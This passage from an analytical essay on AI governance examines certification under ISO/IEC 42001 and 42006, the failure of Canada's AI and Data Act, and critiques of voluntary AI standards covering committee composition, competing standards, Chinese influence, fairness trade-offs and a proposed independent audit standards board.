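The working group anticipated this gap in its 2024 report for the Schwartz Reisman Institute. It noted that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and it doubted that management-system certificates would satisfy laws that call for the certification of particular AI systems. Certification experts follow ISO/IEC 17021 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products. The group wanted them to agree on common rules for its joint certificates.

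ISO/IEC 42006 now provides part of the connection by allowing a product certification scheme to include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and reuse its documents, which avoids repeating checks. For the lender, the management audit would show that staff test and approve each new version of the model. A product assessor would then test the current version on the Spanish bank's past loans. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers without credit cards an average default risk of 20%, about 200 of them should have defaulted. If only 60 did, the model greatly overestimates the risk for such borrowers, even if the lender manages it well.

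Joint certification would add the most for systems like this one, because the Act leaves their assessment to the provider. A joint certificate would give the bank independent evidence about the model, which neither the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor the lender's own declaration can provide. The lender would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

### Canada's failed bill

The lender might also have faced a law written for AI at home in Canada. The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The Act would have applied to "high-impact" systems, which later regulations were to define. Those responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor the results. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system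 and tell the minister if it was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an independent audit if there were grounds to suspect a breach.

Because the bill left so much open, the government published a companion document in March 2023 to explain its plans. The government gave systems that affect access to credit as an example of what might count as high-impact, and it expected qualified independent auditors to have a role. The Responsible AI Institute supported the document that year. Shankar led the institute's policy work at the time, but the institute's support is not evidence of his personal view of the bill.

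He commented on the bill only briefly in an April 2024 interview. He mentioned the government's continued support for it as part of a "huge weekend for Canadian AI policy", along with the government's plan for an AI safety institute like those in the United States and Britain. He later named the bill as a possible example of new AI statutes. He did not discuss its definitions, powers or penalties, so his comments hardly amount to an endorsement of its text.

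The safety institute opened in November 2024. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on regulation, and no general AI statute appears to have replaced the bill.

The working group had counted on laws of this kind to create demand for certification. Canada has an accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 but no AI statute that its certificates could support. The lender still has to obey other laws. Human rights legislation prohibits discrimination in services, and Quebec's privacy law entitles people to learn the main reasons for a fully automated decision about them. If the lender is federally regulated, it will also have to follow the banking supervisor's new guideline on model risk, which covers AI and takes effect in May 2027.

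## Objections to voluntary standards and Shankar's replies

Shankar's fullest answer to his critics is *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape*, an essay he wrote with Phil Dawson of Armilla AI (Shankar and Dawson, 2024). In it, they respond to people who oppose standards and certification programmes on democratic grounds. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, published the essay on 30 January 2024, but most of it seems to date from 2023, since they treat the EU's AI Act as a proposal.

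The essay addresses four objections: that voluntary schemes distract policymakers from passing laws, that large companies dominate standards work, that small organisations are confused by competing standards, and that China's influence makes democratic values unlikely to prevail. It names no one who holds these views, but critics have since made most of these arguments in detail.

### Voluntary schemes and legislation

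A company that has joined a voluntary scheme can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. Legislators who believe this may put off a law, and the company can easily drop the scheme later. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, accuse some companies of "preempting regulation through voluntary frameworks". One of their examples is an industry-led group they call Responsible.AI, apparently Shankar's former institute. They offer no evidence of the group's motives, and the Institute had publicly supported the Canadian government's plans for a binding AI law.

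A voluntary standard can fail even when a company acts in good faith. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) imagines a company whose ethics team wants a panel of ordinary people to advise on its products. The risk team can't work out how to pay the panel or protect trade secrets, and the product team has never run anything like it. With no regulator or fine to force a decision, the company never sets up the panel, but it can still say it follows the standard.

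Shankar and Dawson reply that policymakers should use standards and certification to support legislation, not to replace it. A legislature could set an objective and rely on standards to apply it to lending or recruitment. It could also write certification marks into the law.

That is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what legislators do once a voluntary scheme exists. The essay welcomed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave NIST's voluntary framework a larger role in government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the US had no general AI statute to fall back on. Canada's bill died because Parliament was prorogued, not because MPs thought certificates were enough. The EU passed its law before most of the supporting standards existed. None of these cases shows a voluntary scheme displacing a law, though the American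 one shows how quickly a policy built on voluntary guidance can lose its backing.

Voluntary schemes can also lead to legislation. In October 2024 Shankar interviewed Scott Cooper, a former vice president of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for Enzai's podcast. Shankar's episode notes, *International standards from 1840 to the Age of AI* (2025), list toy safety among the topics. Chinese manufacturers, American retailers and accredited testing companies had built a system of checks that later became part of hard law. Enzai's summary of the episode, *International standards from 1840 to the age of AI* (2024), credits Cooper with the view that standards are "the essential bridge from ethics to AI law". That view is close to Shankar's own, but he does not endorse it in his notes. The toy example also supports voluntary standards less than it seems to, because Congress made the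 American toy standard mandatory in 2008, after companies had recalled millions of toys.

### Who sits on the committees

Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and experts usually pay their own travel costs. Large companies can afford this more easily than charities or small firms. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure the effect on membership of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the CEN-CENELEC committee that writes harmonised standards for the AI Act. It searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%.

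The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry. In its reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

Much of the disagreement may be about consultants. If all 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample counted as independents, the non-corporate share would be 62% (89 of 143). But the group's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them, and consultants do not have to name their clients. Both counts are also uncertain. The Commission says the committee has more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search missed many of them. The Commission also did not tell the Ombudsman how many experts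 answered the questionnaire.

A head count also doesn't show how the voting works. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made the same point in a meeting and turned out to "have the same line manager". The organization also found that only two of the 89 members of the British national committee were from civil society.

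Shankar and Dawson accept that leaving standards to multinationals would exclude small businesses, indigenous groups, researchers and activists. They want governments to fund these groups' participation, pay for pilots and publish guidance for smaller organisations.

The EU already does some of this. It gives an average of about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in all kinds of standards work. According to the European Commission, the small-business organisation now leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the AI work.

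Large companies have not always got their way. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to be the quality management standard under the AI Act. The committee went through it line by line and departed from it where the Act required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, which may have suited companies in no hurry to comply, though there is no proof that anyone intended the delay.

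Public funding can help smaller participants attend meetings and even chair them. But the four organisations cannot vote on the standards, and they have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees where many European standards begin. More than a third of the drafts on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Fixing these problems would take new rules on votes, access and consultants' clients, as well as the funding proposed in the essay.

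### How many standards compete

A small company that wants to manage its AI well has to choose among documents from ISO and IEC, NIST, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and many others. Larger businesses worry about this too. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce warns of overlaps, duplications and divergences among standards.

Schiff, who shares a Purdue course with Shankar, analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute. He sorted them by the Hub's categories of sector, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, each had more than 50 entries.

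The 517 standards do not all compete with one another. The Hub lists some versions separately, including three of one IEEE standard, and it also counts unfinished drafts. Many of the documents cover very different subjects, such as automated vehicles and AI that nudges people's behaviour. Schiff himself cites research that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, a number that rarely concerns buyers.

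Schiff's evidence that standards overlap is more worrying. IEEE alone has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on ethics, covering subjects such as transparency, bias and wellbeing, but offers no tool for choosing between them. Each standard refers to others, some of which a company must also follow to comply, and those refer to still more. He thinks many organisations never trace all these references.

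In the essay, Shankar and Dawson reply that governments should say, both in their guidance and when they buy AI, which standards and certification programmes they consider important. They also point to companies that sell technology for putting standards into practice, including Armilla, where Dawson worked.

The European Commission sent a clear signal of this kind when it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirements. Those requirements now have their own standard, EN 18286. Vendors need such signals because even Schiff names ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that may bring a presumption of conformity under the Act.

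But a clear signal in one place can mean more work for a company that sells in several. A vendor that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for its American customers must now consider a second standard for Europe. Shankar and Dawson expected government signals to bring democratic countries' standards closer together, but in this case the EU moved away from the international standard. To spare small vendors the extra work, governments would also have to accept each other's standards. Until then, Schiff suggests that organisations settle for a framework that is good enough for their needs and add others as they grow. That is sensible for voluntary standards, but companies must still meet legal requirements.

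### China and democratic values

Shankar and Dawson describe critics' objection that standards written with China are unlikely to protect democratic values. They mention reports that the Chinese government places sympathetic people in key standards posts, funds delegates from companies such as Huawei and sometimes tells Chinese organisations to vote as a bloc. In 2023 the Biden administration accused China of promoting standards "irrespective of technical merit" to entrench its market position. China also supplies much of the digital infrastructure in emerging markets, so its preferences could spread with its equipment.

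The authors reply that standards work has always been political. They argue that democracies should take part more, encourage emerging democracies such as India to do the same, and watch China while working with it where both sides benefit. They warn that if democracies overreact, engineers may stop contributing and the AI economy may split into blocs.

There is little public evidence of how much influence China has over AI standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. A chair can steer discussion, but ANSI, the American standards body, runs the committee's secretariat, and each participating country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes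 are against it. China therefore needs allies both to pass a standard and to block one. On JTC 21, the group found four current Huawei employees and nobody from any other Chinese company, compared with four people each from Microsoft and IBM. These numbers do not measure influence, but they give no sign of Chinese control.

The reply's assumption that democracies want the same things has held up less well. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies, much as the essay recommended. But it also calls on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. China's own plan, published the same month, backed AI standards work through ISO, IEC and the ITU.

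The EU has grown warier of international standards. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, describe a Commission draft from January 2025 that limited references to other standards, partly to stop Europe from adopting ISO material that conflicts with the AI Act. Earlier, the Commission had left the telecoms standards body ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American as well as Chinese companies had become dominant there. More American and European delegates might dilute China's influence, but they would not settle what a standard on bias should contain, because their governments now disagree about that.

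### Fundamental rights and the limits of expertise

Even if funding gave companies, unions and charities equal weight on every committee, unelected groups would still be making decisions about people's rights. The essay does not address this objection directly.

Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, compares the rules for AI with those for boats. EU law sets a maximum noise level for watercraft in decibels, and engineers work out how to meet it. The draft AI Act required an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk systems, so someone still had to decide how many errors are acceptable and who should bear them.

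That decision cannot be made mathematically. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics found it unfair to Black defendants by one measure, but it was fair by another.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of those it flags would in fact do so:

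| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The software is equally reliable for both groups, yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The software cannot equalise all three rates as long as it makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, and choosing which of the three matters most is a decision about justice.

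Gornet and Maxwell would let standards define fairness measures, provide a common vocabulary and explain how to carry out an impact assessment. They would leave regulators and judges to decide, case by case, which measure is right for a particular use and how much unfairness is acceptable. But as with NIST's guidance, an auditor could not pass or fail a system on such a standard alone, and a company could follow it perfectly and still discriminate.

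Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw want the European Commission to take over politically disputed standards and issue them as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to do this, but said it would reconsider if the committee's standards proved inadequate. It pointed out that its officials observe the committee and review the drafts, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission decides what happens after an objection, so Parliament and the member states do not have a veto.

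Shankar concedes at the end of the essay that AI experts cannot avoid "making hard choices" by relying on soft law. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reported that the working group he contributed to also wanted governments to set the objectives. But his proposal to fund more participants does not solve the problem. Galvagna also supports wider participation, but concludes that it is unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance that standards writers need.

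Shankar's suggestion that legislators write certification marks into law could make things worse. The Responsible AI Institute chose its own 50% pass mark for bias and fairness. If a law required the Institute's certificate without setting a threshold, a private body would in effect decide how much unfairness the law allows. His position is defensible only if legislators set the threshold first.

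### Independent boards for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that a company's checks on itself easily become "safety-washing". They think outside audits are better but need credible standards, and that the audits will also lack credibility if the industry controls those standards. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board, modelled partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies. AI companies would take part in the board's work alongside auditors, regulators and the public, but would not control it.

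The board would be permanent because AI changes fast. Within a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what the later ones could do. A standing board could issue new guidance as new questions came up, as FASB does for accounting.

The proposal would also change what the public learns from an audit. In ordinary certification, a company can fix the faults an auditor finds and receive its certificate without buyers ever hearing about them. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report safety failures even after the company has fixed them. If an auditor found that a lender's model wrongly rejected older loan applicants, the lender could correct the model within weeks, but a bank thinking of buying the model would still want to know that the lender's own tests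 had missed the problem.

Shankar agrees with part of this. He has long wanted independent third parties to do the audits. The essay also calls for government-funded research to develop and validate methods for assessing generative AI, which implies that the existing methods were inadequate. ISO/IEC 42006 has since set rules for the independence and competence of auditors who certify AI management systems. But the standard came from the same ISO and IEC process that critics say industry dominates, and it does not cover the Institute's badges. Shankar and Dawson do not say who should write the rules for audits or how to keep that body independent of the companies it affects.

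Manheim and colleagues also leave much open, including the board's funding, its structure and whether it should accredit auditors. They hope that companies, auditors and governments will agree to create it. By contrast, the American securities regulator recognises FASB's standards for listed companies, and federal law requires those companies to help fund it. Without a similar law, an AI board would depend on AI companies for its money and authority while trying to make their audits credible.
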